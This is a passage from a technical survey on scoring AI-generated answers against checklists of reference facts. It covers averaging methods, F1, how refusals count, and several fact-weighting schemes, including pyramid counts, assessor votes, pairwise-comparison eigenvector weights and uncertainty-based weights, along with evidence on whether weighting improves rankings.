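The reference-only method scores the true and false destinations the same. It suits questions where a good answer should contain nothing beyond the reference, but on other questions it penalises useful additions. Checking an outside source distinguishes the two destinations. Neither version of F1 accounts for how serious an error is, so Answer B still ranks first despite its false death toll.

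### Averaging across questions

A test has many questions, so researchers also have to decide how to combine their scores. They can calculate a score for each question and average the results, or pool the items from all the questions and calculate one score. Suppose a test has one question with 2 items and another with 20:

| System | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average of the two scores | All items pooled |
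|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 of 2 | 5 of 20 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Y | 1 of 2 | 12 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

System X scores higher when all questions count equally, but System Y does when all items count equally. Pooling items across questions gives more weight to questions with long lists, and a list may be long only because its builder split the facts into small pieces. Averaging by question avoids this, but one mistaken verdict on a two-item list changes that question's score by 50 points. Pradeep and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues, and the TREC question answering tracks all average by question.

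Dang and Lin discuss a similar choice for cases where assessors disagree over which items are essential. One method combines their opinions into a weight for each item. The other scores the answer against each assessor's list of essential items and averages the scores, which estimates how well the answer would satisfy a group of real users. The two methods gave almost identical results in their data, but this may not hold when question lists differ greatly in length.

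F1 also depends on whether it is calculated for each answer and then averaged, or calculated once from the average precision and recall. Jafari and colleagues report an average precision of 8.0% and an average recall of 5.0% for Llama 3.1 8B on biographies. Those averages would give an F1 of 6.2%, but the reported F1 is 4.0% because they calculate it for each answer first. The average of the separate F1 scores can never be higher than the F1 of the averages, and it is much lower when answers with high precision tend to have low recall. For example, if one answer has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.18, but the F1 of the averages is 0.50.

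A scoring method also has to specify how refusals count. Min and colleagues leave them out of the average, which helps models that decline difficult questions. ChatGPT answered 85.8% of the biography requests, and its precision of 58.3% would fall to 50.0% if each refusal counted as zero. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model that almost never refused, would fall only from 42.5% to 42.3%. Manes and colleagues include refusals in their main results. For GPT-3.5 with worked examples and retrieved documents, leaving refusals out raises comprehensiveness from 62.9% to 65.5%, but also contradictions from 15.4 to 16.1 per 100 answers.

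## Assigning weights to facts

The scoring formulas need a weight for every item. Methods differ in what the weight measures and in who sets it, for instance a panel of doctors, a group of writers or a language model.

### Three meanings of a weight

A weight can express how important a fact is to the reader, how much harm follows if an answer omits or misstates it, or how reliable the verdict on it is. A fact can rate high on one of these and low on another. A patient who asks how quickly an antidepressant works mainly wants a number of weeks. A warning about a dangerous drug interaction doesn't answer that question, but omitting it could do serious harm. If the answer words the warning loosely, a judge may struggle to decide whether it counts as stated, which makes the verdict less reliable but doesn't make the warning less important.

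Omitting a fact and getting it wrong can also do different amounts of harm. An answer that doesn't mention the maximum dose of a painkiller sends the reader to the packet, while one that doubles the dose could poison them. A score can therefore give each item two weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i - \sum_i h_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the answer states item *i*, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer contradicts it, $w_i$ is the credit for stating it and $h_i$ is the penalty for contradicting it. If every credit is 1 and every penalty is the same, the formula becomes the combined score of the previous section.

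In K-QA, Manes and colleagues give an answer no credit for stating an optional fact, but they penalize it as much for contradicting an optional fact as for contradicting an essential one.

### Two-level labels

The simplest method sorts facts into essential and optional. In K-QA, the six doctors who had split the answers into statements marked a statement "Must Have" if it was crucial to tell the patient and "Nice to Have" if it was helpful but not clinically crucial. For example, they marked three of the four statements from an answer about itching from ringworm as essential, and the fourth as optional because it had nothing to do with the itching.

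The six doctors discussed the labels until they reached a consensus, labelling 892 statements essential and 697 optional, or about 4.4 and 3.5 per answer. This took about 20 hours of the doctors' time and cost about $1,500. That averages 45 seconds of one doctor's time per statement, so all six can hardly have debated each one. The method relies on discussion leading to the best label and not just to the most confident doctor's. It also hides disagreement, because a statement that divided the panel can get the same label as one that everybody found crucial.

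Pradeep and colleagues used GPT-4o to weight facts in their AutoNuggetizer program. The model receives the search query and up to ten facts at a time, but no source documents. It labels a fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if the fact is worthwhile but not essential, without giving reasons. Since a full draft can have 30 facts, the model often labels a fact without having all the others in its input.

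The automatic lists have a higher share of essential facts than the lists that NIST assessors wrote or edited for the same queries:

| Queries | List | Average items | Essential (%) | Essential items per list, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | edited by assessors | 14.1 | 61.1 | 8.6 |
| 36 | automatic | 18.2 | 66.2 | 12.0 |
| 20 | written by assessors | 13.7 | 59.0 | 8.1 |
| 20 | automatic | 18.7 | 70.3 | 13.1 |
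| 301 | automatic | 18.7 | 72.5 | 13.6 |

Pradeep and colleagues suggest that people apply a stricter standard. But the lists also contain different facts, and AutoNuggetizer cuts each list to 20 items after labelling, which removes mostly optional ones. This cut could explain much of the gap. For example, if a draft has 25 facts and 15 are essential, removing five optional facts raises the essential share from 60% to 75% without changing any labels.

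Having too few essential facts leads to the zero scores described in the previous section. In TREC's 2005 comparison, the only essential fact about the F-16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974. In *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) counted 189 questions from 2003 to 2005, of which 10 had one essential fact and 41 had two. They argue that whether a system returns the only essential fact often depends on luck. To reduce this effect, they replaced the two labels with a finer scale taken from research on summaries.

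### Weights from counts

In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau used the pyramid method to infer the importance of facts from what people chose to write, so nobody had to rate importance directly. Several people each summarised the same documents in about 100 words, and the weight of each unit of content was the number of summaries that contained it.

In one example, four people summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused of it, so this unit has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so the date has a weight of 3. The date means little without the accusation, and Nenkova and Passonneau found that when two units are related, the one with the lower weight usually depends on the other.

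The name comes from the shape of the results, with a few units that everyone mentions at the top and many that only one person mentions at the bottom. Four summaries contained about 34 to 40 different units, far more than a 100-word text can hold. The score therefore compares a summary with the best possible summary containing the same number of units, not with the whole list:

$$P = \frac{\text{total weight of the summary's units}}{\text{highest total weight possible with that many units}}$$

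Suppose two units have a weight of 4 and four have a weight of 3. The best summary with four units would include both units of weight 4 and any two of weight 3, for a total of 14. A summary with units of weight 4, 3, 3 and 1 totals 11, so it scores 11/14, or 0.79. Units that none of the human summaries contain have a weight of 0 but count towards the length, so padding lowers the score.

*The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) added a version of the pyramid score that is closer to recall. It compares each summary with the best possible summary as long as the average human one, so it does not penalize extra material.

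Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes all the writers are equally good at the task. It also assumes that a fact's importance is proportional to the number of summaries that contain it, so a fact in four summaries matters four times as much as a fact in one. They call this weighting the most natural choice but say that other weights would work too.

Small groups of writers give unstable weights. One human summary of a strike at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other summaries but 0.52 against nine. It contained three of the four facts weighted most heavily with three summaries, but several facts it lacked gained weight with nine, including the president's role in ending the shutdown. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that the method needs at least five summaries.

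Weighting each fact by the number of answers that mention it also helps with the two historians who wrote different answers about the Titanic. Both mentioned the iceberg, the sinking and the deaths, so these facts get a weight of 2 each. The lifeboats, the shipyard, the rescue by the Carpathia and the new safety rules get 1 each. The weights add up to 10, and each historian's answer scores 0.80, compared with 0.60 on a checklist made from the other's answer alone. The score rises partly because each answer helped set the weights, so a fair test would use a third historian's answer.

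The counts have to come from people who chose what to include. Nenkova and colleagues point out that TREC's fact lists came mostly from the output of automatic systems, so a fact's appearance there was no evidence that it mattered. Answers from language models have the same problem. If four models all mention the Belfast shipyard, they may do so because it appears often in their training data.

#### Counting votes on a fixed list

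Collecting several reference answers for every question is expensive, so Lin and Demner-Fushman kept TREC's existing lists and asked nine more people to label each fact as vital or okay. With the original assessor's label, each fact had ten votes. A fact's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest number of vital votes any fact received for that question. The table shows the result for AARP, an American organisation for older people.

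| Fact | Original label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest seniors' organisation | vital | 1.0 |
| Members must be 50 or over | vital | 0.9 |
| More than 30 million members | vital | 0.8 |
| Largest dues-paying organisation | vital | 0.7 |
| Volunteers do most of the work | okay | 0.2 |
| Spends heavily on research and education | okay | 0.1 |
| Receives millions for product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
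| Receives millions from product endorsements | okay | 0.1 |
| Shortened its name to attract baby boomers | okay | 0.0 |

The weights add up to 3.9. An answer that gives only AARP's size and the number of its members scores 1.8 out of 3.9, or 0.46, compared with 0.50 under the original labels. An answer that mentions only the volunteers and the research spending scores 0.08 instead of zero. Dividing by the highest count makes the weights easier to read but doesn't affect recall, because it divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number.

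Dang and Lin report that when NIST tried this method in 2006, each assessor needed only a couple of hours to label the facts for 75 questions. Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five assessors, because adding more hardly reduced the number of questions on which the typical system scored zero.

The voters can only weigh facts that the original assessor listed, so voting can't add any that were missed. They also worked quickly, from brief notes that the assessor had written for private use. And they have no limit on how many facts they can call vital, whereas someone limited to 100 words has to leave most facts out.

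A weight based on votes also does not represent any particular reader. For a question about Prince Edward's wedding, the fact that the Queen gave the couple the titles Earl and Countess of Wessex was marked vital in four of nine sets of labels. The highest count for any fact on the list was six, so this fact's weight is 4/6, or 0.67, although each set of labels had it as either vital or not. Dang and Lin raise the objection that such weights model a "mythical average user". Scoring an answer separately against each person's labels and then averaging the scores avoids this. Dang and Lin add that weighting each fact implies that some facts are interesting in themselves, while averaging over people implies that interest depends on the reader.

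### Numbers from experts or models

Experts or a language model can also assign numerical weights directly. Experts set the weights in HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with general rubrics. *Not All Criteria Matter* calls expert weighting costly and hard to extend to large collections. Using a model is cheaper, but the model has to process the whole list at once and express each fact's importance as a number. The paper cites earlier findings that models rate text inconsistently and that one rating can influence the next. Some projects average several sets of weights from the same model to reduce this variation, while others ask for a few broad levels of importance instead of exact numbers.

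Weights can also imply more than the person or model assigning them intends. An expert who gives one fact 10 points and two others 5 each may mean only that the first fact matters more, but an answer with only the first fact will score the same as an answer with only the other two. One way to check a set of weights is to ask whether a reader would consider two such answers equally good.

Jafari and colleagues had a language model rate each reference fact from 1 to 5 on two scales. Relevance is how directly the fact helps answer the question. Salience is how central it is to the subject. They convert each rating to a number between 0 and 1 and add the results, so the weight of fact *i* is

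$$w_i = a\,\frac{r_i - 1}{4} + b\,\frac{s_i - 1}{4}$$

where $r_i$ is its relevance, $s_i$ is its salience, and $a$ and $b$ set how much each scale counts. Their combined score sets both to 1. If the model gave the Titanic's death toll 5 on both scales and the Belfast shipyard 2 on both, their weights would be 2 and 0.5. The death toll would count four times as much, although its ratings are only two and a half times as high. A fact rated 1 on both scales would count for nothing.

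The salience and relevance scales overlap. The instructions to the model define salience as how important a sentence is for answering the question, compared with the other sentences, and the top relevance rating partly as being "crucial to the answer". A model that follows these instructions will often give a fact similar ratings on both scales, so adding them may partly count the same judgement twice.

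Besides weighting recall with these numbers, a grader can use them to rank the facts and keep only the top few. Jafari and colleagues tried keeping one fact, five facts or all of them, and compared the combined score with each scale alone.

When Jafari and colleagues kept only one fact, models often did worse if it was chosen by relevance alone than by the combined score. Choosing it by salience alone worked about as well as using the combined score, and sometimes slightly better. They infer that models tend to cover the most prominent fact first. When they kept all the facts, the combined score gave higher recall than salience alone, but relevance alone often matched or slightly exceeded the combined score. Overall, models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full list.

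This last finding would matter when choosing a score, because recall over all facts could make a model look worse at the essentials than it is. The comparison of the scales is weaker evidence. Jafari and colleagues prefer the combined score partly because it gives the most robust recall, but high recall under a set of weights doesn't show that those weights are more accurate. Testing their accuracy would require people's own judgements of which facts matter.

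### Weights from pairwise comparisons

It may be easier to say which of two facts matters more than to give each a number. *Not All Criteria Matter*, published in October 2026, builds a full set of weights from such comparisons. Its name for the method is Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting. The tests used general rubrics, but the procedure would work the same way on a list of facts:

1. A language model sees the question, the full list and two highlighted items. It chooses the one that should carry more weight, or answers "neutral", and gives a short reason.
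2. The program repeats the comparison with the two items in the opposite order, because models can favour whichever item comes first.
3. The program records a winner only if both answers agree. Otherwise it treats the two items as equal.
4. It enters the results for all pairs in a table and calculates the weights from the table.
5. It checks how far the comparisons contradict one another. If they conflict too much, the model repeats them all with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The program keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

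The model never sees any of the answers under test, so the weights are the same for all of them.

The table is a reciprocal matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if item } i \text{ wins} \\ 1/\rho & \text{if item } j \text{ wins} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed ratio greater than 1. Thomas Saaty, who developed this kind of matrix in the 1970s, allowed for different strengths of preference. With a fixed ratio, the model only has to pick a winner.

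Each entry is meant to equal the ratio of two weights, $w_i/w_j$. Usually no set of weights fits every entry, so the program uses the principal eigenvector, which is the set of positive weights that satisfies

$$A\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Multiplying the weights by the matrix increases them all by the same factor, $\lambda_{\max}$, so their proportions don't change.

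#### A case with three facts

Suppose the model ranks three facts about the Titanic, with the sinking above the death toll and the death toll above the shipyard. With a ratio of 2, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The calculation starts with three equal weights, then repeatedly multiplies them by the matrix and rescales the result to add up to 1. The first round amounts to adding up each row, which gives 5, 3.5 and 2, or 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19 after rescaling. With further rounds, the weights settle at about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

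The sinking now weighs about 1.6 times as much as the death toll and 2.5 times as much as the shipyard, although the matrix entry for each comparison is 2. The weights are a compromise because the entries conflict. If the sinking counts twice as much as the death toll, and the death toll twice as much as the shipyard, the sinking should count four times as much as the shipyard, but the fixed ratio makes that entry 2 as well.

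To measure such conflicts, the program uses the fact that $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of items, *n*, when all the entries fit together, and exceeds it when they don't:

$$\text{consistency index} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}, \qquad \text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{consistency index}}{\text{average index of random matrices of the same size}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 3.054, so the index is 0.027. Saaty's average for random matrices with three items is about 0.58, which gives a consistency ratio of about 0.05. If the model's comparisons had been circular, ranking the sinking above the death toll, the death toll above the shipyard and the shipyard above the sinking, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be 3.5, the ratio would be about 0.43, and all three weights would be equal.

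The check also depends on $\rho$. With $\rho = 5$ instead of 2, the same ranking has a consistency ratio of about 0.25, even though the model's comparisons don't contradict each other. *Not All Criteria Matter* acknowledges that a fixed ratio creates some inconsistency and proves that the weights still preserve the order of any ranking without contradictions. But a strict threshold could trigger an unnecessary second round of comparisons.

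#### Limits of the method

The fixed ratio also limits how far apart the weights can be. Each entry is at most $\rho^2$ times any other entry in its column, so no weight can be more than $\rho^2$ times another. With a ratio of 2, the limit is four, however long the list. In the example, an answer that states only the sinking scores 0.49, while one that gives the death toll and the shipyard but omits the sinking scores 0.51. A higher ratio would reverse the order, but the right ratio can't be determined from the comparisons. The researchers chose it separately for each set of test questions.

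The number of requests grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of *n* items needs $n(n-1)$ requests, which is 20 for five facts and 380 for twenty, and a second round doubles the number. In the tests, GPT-4.1 processed between about 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens (word fragments) per question. Each question needs these requests only once, however many answers there are to grade. MAPLE, an earlier method that the paper describes, also compares criteria in pairs and uses several language models, but it doesn't check whether the comparisons contradict one another.

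The instructions suit tasks with explicit demands better than open questions. They tell the model to put anything the user asked for above general quality and to answer "neutral" unless the question gives a reason to prefer one item. "What happened to the Titanic?" gives little reason to put the lifeboats above the shipyard, so many comparisons might be ties, leaving the weights nearly equal. A medical warning that the patient didn't ask about might also get a low weight, because the comparison measures importance to the request rather than harm. The paper warns that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare, and suggests adding expert comparisons.

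### Weights that depend on the verdicts

All these methods set the weights before anyone grades an answer. Other methods adjust them afterwards, using the verdicts.

One reason to weight facts unequally is that they can overlap. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter*, three criteria reward the same recommendation about longer opening hours. With equal weights, an answer that makes the recommendation scores higher than a more informative one that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The AARP list has a similar flaw, because it includes the product endorsements twice.

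A program can find such cases by grading a sample of answers and looking for items whose verdicts are correlated. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* uses this approach to give correlated criteria less weight. The two endorsement items would always receive the same verdict, so they would share the credit.

However, two items can correlate without repeating each other. Most answers that mention the Titanic's sinking probably also mention the deaths. These facts are separate and both essential, but a program that uses only correlations would reduce their weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* makes the related objection that this method ignores importance. The weights also depend on which answers the program samples. If every answer in the sample states a fact, the verdicts on that fact never vary, so the program can't calculate a correlation for it.

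An item's weight can also depend on how certain the judge is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, give the judge each criterion in six wordings and use the majority verdict. The more the six verdicts differ, the less weight the item gets.

To decide how much lower, they use about 2,000 earlier verdicts for which the correct label is known. For each of these, they calculate the gap between the correct label (1 or 0) and the share of the six wordings that produced a 1. The gap is 0 if all six verdicts were right and 1 if all six were wrong. For a new item, they calculate the gap between that share and the majority verdict. With *N* earlier verdicts, the item's weight before rescaling is

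$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1 + \text{number of earlier verdicts with at least as large a gap}}{N + 1}$$

The weights for each answer are then rescaled to add up to 1. If all six verdicts agree, the gap is 0 and the weight before rescaling is 1. If 85% of the earlier verdicts were unanimous and correct, a single dissenting verdict on a new item would cut its weight to about 0.15.

With this formula, the probability that a verdict is correct but receives a weight of 0.05 or less, before rescaling, is at most 5%, and the same holds for any other threshold. This guarantee requires the earlier verdicts to resemble the new ones. Pan and colleagues took their earlier verdicts from general rubrics, so a fact checklist would need its own set. Rewording a criterion, like repeating a verdict, misses systematic errors.

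Because these weights differ from one answer to the next, they can reward vagueness. Suppose an answer clearly states four of the five Titanic items but says only that "many hundreds drowned". For the death toll, five of the six wordings lead to "not stated" and one leads to "stated". The majority verdict of "not stated" therefore gets a weight of 0.15, and the answer scores 4 out of 4.15, or 0.96. An answer that states the same four items and doesn't mention any deaths gets a unanimous "not stated" and scores 0.80. The vague answer arguably deserves a little more credit, but it gets almost full marks because the split verdict reduced the weight of one of the most important facts on the list.

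## Whether weighting improves the score

Setting weights takes extra work, so it matters whether a weighted score is any better than a plain count of facts. Researchers can test this by keeping the items and verdicts fixed and changing only the weights. They take pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled and count how often it gets the higher score. Most of these tests use general rubrics, so their results apply only indirectly to fact lists.

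### Gains from better weights

*Not All Criteria Matter* tested its method, which derives weights from pairwise comparisons of items, on six sets of labelled pairs. Tied scores counted as half right. The table compares the method with equal weights, with weights requested directly from a language model, and with a method that gives less weight to items whose verdicts are correlated.

| Test set | Equal weights | Requested directly | Less weight for correlated items | Pairwise comparisons |
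|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 |

Scoring with pairwise weights identified the better answer in about one to four more pairs per hundred than scoring with equal weights. Asking the model directly for weights gained less than one percentage point at best and did worse than equal weights on two sets. Asking it for a few broad levels of importance worked better, beating equal weights on all six sets.

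The method based on correlations also beat equal weights on every set, although it doesn't account for how important each item is. On ResearchQA it came within 0.2 points of the pairwise method. Some of the benefit of weighting may therefore come from not counting the same thing twice. Removing overlapping items from the checklist could also achieve this.

The researchers chose the pairwise method's settings separately for each test set, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat the strongest alternative on average over four of the sets.

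The choice of judge often mattered more than the weights. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.589 when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and 0.802 when Gemini 3.5 Flash was. Pairwise weights added 1.8 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 2.8 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On ResearchQA, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, pairwise weights lowered accuracy from 0.583 to 0.580.

Many of the criteria did not concern facts. In one example, a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. A fact checklist has no items for headings or friendliness, so equal weights should distort its scores less. JudgeBench is probably the most relevant of the six sets to fact checking, since its labels reflect factual and logical correctness. The gain on JudgeBench was 2.1 points.

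The paper also used the scores to train three small models. The smallest model's length-adjusted win rate against reference answers was 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% with pairwise weights. GPT-4.1 both supplied the weights and judged the results, so part of this improvement may reflect its preferences.

Weights can also come from human preferences. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops, learned weights for several writing abilities from people's choices between answers. On new comparisons, scores using one set of weights for all tasks matched people's choices 85.2% of the time. Separate weights for each task raised this to 89.0%, which was 6.4 percentage points higher than with equal weights. The scores measured writing quality, and the new comparisons came from tasks already used to learn the weights.

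### Results without a consistent gain

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no consistent gain from more elaborate scoring. Their analysis of rubrics used 1,500 questions from HealthBench and RubricBench. To compare scoring methods, they kept the criteria and verdicts the same and changed only the way they combined them into a score. The simplest method weighted each criterion by a language model's rating of its importance from 1 to 5. The others reduced the weights of correlated criteria, combined scores branch by branch in a tree of topics, or did both. The table shows how often each method chose the preferred answer.

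| Scoring method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge (%) | Llama 3.1 405B as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings from 1 to 5 | 73.20 | 73.00 |
| Less weight for correlated criteria | 72.20 | 73.27 |
| Branch by branch | 72.60 | 71.33 |
| Branch by branch, less weight for correlated criteria | 72.53 | 71.33 |

The only improvement was 0.27 points, or at most four of the 1,500 questions. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than the final calculation.

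But the experiment didn't test equal weights. Its simplest method already used importance ratings, so the results show that further adjustments added little, but not whether weighting itself helps. The experiment also didn't include pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't contradict the gains from that method. An adjustment for correlated criteria helped on all six sets in one study but had mixed results in the other, possibly because the studies used different baselines.

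Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, compared equal weights with the weights supplied with a set of rubrics and with weights learned from labelled examples. They used two judges and five ways of converting a judge's confidence into a score, which gave ten comparisons. In four comparisons, the supplied weights put more groups of answers in exactly the right order than equal weights did; in four they put fewer, and in two the same number. The learned weights did better than equal weights in nine.

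This test favours equal weights, because Fan and colleagues define the correct order by the number of criteria each answer meets. Weights that reflect importance can improve on equal weights only by offsetting the judge's errors or breaking ties. Ties are common with yes-or-no verdicts, and a tie between answers that should differ counts as an error. This may be why the supplied weights helped both judges when verdicts were yes or no, raising the share of correct orders from 30.7% to 32.1% for one and from 56.8% to 58.5% for the other.

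Equal weights don't give checklist items equal influence on the average score. An item's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how well the judge separates answers that meet it from answers that don't. Suppose a judge marks a clearly worded item as met in 95% of the answers that meet it and 5% of those that don't, a difference of 90 percentage points. For a vague item, the figures might be 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. With equal weights, the clear item has more than twice as much influence as the vague one.

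Equalising the influence of each criterion can make the ranking worse. When Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels and the smaller judge's unconverted confidence scores, the share of correct orders on one dataset fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. With yes-or-no verdicts, the share changed by less than one point, falling on one dataset and rising on another. The correction magnifies a badly judged item's errors along with its influence, and a high weight on a vaguely worded essential fact would do the same. Rewording the item first would be safer.

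### Why different weights often give the same ranking

If one answer includes every checklist fact that another does and at least one more, it scores higher under any positive weights. Weights can change the order only when each answer includes a fact that the other omits. An answer that includes more facts of one kind tends to include more of the other kinds too, so weighting leaves the order unchanged in many comparisons.

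The argument for equal weights is much older than language models. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that predicted outcomes by adding up several measures. One used ten measures to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students. These are the correlations between the predictions and the actual grades:

| Method | Correlation with grades |
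|---|---|
| Predictions by fellow students | 0.33 |
| Random positive weights, on average | 0.51 |
| Weights fitted to the data, tested on other students | 0.57 |
| Equal weights | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to the data, tested on the same students | 0.69 |

Fitted weights do best on the data used to fit them, partly because they fit chance patterns in it. On new students, they did slightly worse than equal weights. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same results. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, had already proved that equal weights lose almost no accuracy under very general conditions. Fitted weights can still do better when there is plenty of data. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients that Dawes includes, they reached 0.46 on new cases, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

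He gives a simple example with two uncorrelated measures, $X$ and $Y$, that vary equally. The sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ look quite different, but their correlation is 0.80. If the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is $r$, the correlation between the two sums is

$$\frac{4 + 5r}{5 + 4r}$$

With $r = 0.5$ it rises to 0.93. With $r = -0.5$ it falls to 0.50, and with $r = -0.8$ to zero.

The same calculation works for a checklist. Suppose it has $n$ items whose verdicts vary equally, and every pair of items has the same correlation $r$. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. The correlation between the weighted score and the equal-weights score is then

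$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{1 + (n-1)r + (1-r)c^2}}$$

| Checklist | Correlation of scores if items are unrelated | Correlation of scores if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, half with weight 3 and half with weight 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 4 items, half with weight 3 and half with weight 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 20 items, one with as much weight as the other 19 together | 0.44 | 0.76 |

When a checklist has many positively correlated facts, tripling the weight of half of them barely changes the relative scores across all answers. But a small change can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores, so weighting can still gain a few points on tests with closely matched pairs.

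The argument for equal weights is weaker for short lists, because each item makes up more of the total. In the Titanic example, which had five items, the weights determined whether Answer A or Answer B came first. Equal weights also do badly when one fact is decisive, as in the last row of the table. If someone asks whether two drugs are safe together, an answer that gets this wrong is harmful however many side facts it includes.

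Negatively related items are another exception. A strict word limit can create them, because an answer that covers the Titanic's lifeboats and shipyard has less room for the rescue and the new safety rules. Two answers may then state the same number of facts but different ones, so the weights determine which scores higher.

Weights can change the scores without changing the ranking. If every answer states that the ship sank, a higher weight for that fact raises all the scores without reordering them. This doesn't affect which of several systems is best, but it matters a great deal if an answer must reach 80% before a hospital will use it.

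Learning the weights is rarely practical for a checklist made for one question. Dawes advises 15 to 20 observations per measure before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones. By that rule, a list of ten facts would need 150 to 200 answers to the same question, each scored by a human. Weights can be learned from many questions at once if the checklist items stay the same, as with fixed headings that apply to every lawsuit or abilities that recur across many writing tasks.

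### Weights that run backwards

The weights experts assign to items may not match the items' importance. Aich and colleagues tested this on the 60 expert-written rubrics from their study of rubric defects. They had GPT-5.5 play all five specialists on what they call an expert panel, which voted on whether each criterion was essential.

The votes give each criterion a score:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{votes for "essential"} - N/2}{N/2}$$

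With $N = 5$ voters, this score runs from -1, when none call the criterion essential, to 1, when all do. Aich and colleagues then compared the criteria's ranking by expert weight with their ranking by necessity score. They left out 12 rubrics in which all the criteria had the same necessity score. Over the other 48, the average rank correlation was 0.195, so criteria with higher weights tended to have higher necessity scores, but only weakly.

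In 10 of the 48 rubrics, the correlation was negative, meaning that criteria with more weight tended to get fewer votes. This count includes any correlation below zero, however slight. Five votes also allow only six different necessity scores, so a single changed vote could alter the result for a short rubric. The votes are not five independent opinions, because one model generated them for every specialist role. The experts' weights sometimes conflict with GPT-5.5's votes on importance, but this doesn't establish that the experts were wrong, which would take a panel of human specialists to settle.

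### How much an answer keeps after missing an essential fact

A simpler check needs no correlation. Aich and colleagues define failure score retention as the highest score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If no weights are negative, it is

$$\text{failure score retention} = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest weight of an essential item}}{\text{total weight}}$$

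With 20 items of equal weight, an answer that misses one essential fact keeps $1 - 1/20$, or 95%, of the full score. The average for the 60 expert rubrics was also 95.0%. The simulated panel decided which criteria were essential.

One example concerns a memo about whether to freeze a project called Palisade. A badly weighted rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, an error figure and clear headings, but only 1 for the recommendation to keep the freeze in place. A memo without the recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%. A better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the figure and 1 for the filename, so the same memo scores at most 4 out of 9, or 44%.

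Weighting can't always prevent an answer that misses an essential fact from scoring high. If a list has $k$ essential facts, the lightest carries at most $1/k$ of the total weight, even if the optional facts count for nothing. K-QA's lists average about 4.4 essential facts, so an answer to a typical question can miss one and still keep about 77% of the score. The automatic lists that Pradeep and colleagues built average about 13.6, which leaves about 93%. A high retention figure can therefore result from a long list of essential facts as well as from bad weights.

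### Requiring certain facts

A checklist can instead make certain facts compulsory. If $Q$ is the set of required items, and $v_i$ is 1 when an answer states item *i* and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

$$S_{\text{required}} = S \times \prod_{i \in Q} v_i$$

An answer that misses any required item scores zero; otherwise it keeps its ordinary score, $S$. If the sinking and the death toll are required in the Titanic example, then with equal weights Answer A keeps its 0.60, while Answer B falls from 0.80 to zero because it gives the death toll as 150. An answer that covers the lifeboats and the shipyard but never mentions the sinking also scores zero. With weights alone, one fact in a list of 20 would need more than 19 times the weight of each of the others to outweigh the rest combined.

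There are milder versions. A grader can cap the score at, say, 50% when a required fact is missing, or report the required facts as a separate pass or fail. A formula can also give the lowest-scoring item most of the influence. While choosing criteria for their rubrics, Qian and colleagues used a "soft-min":

$$z = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{-8}\right)^{-1/8}$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's probability that an answer meets criterion *i*. If four probabilities are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.74 but the soft-min is 0.12. On a fact checklist, this formula would suit only the required items, because otherwise missing a minor detail would make the whole score very low.

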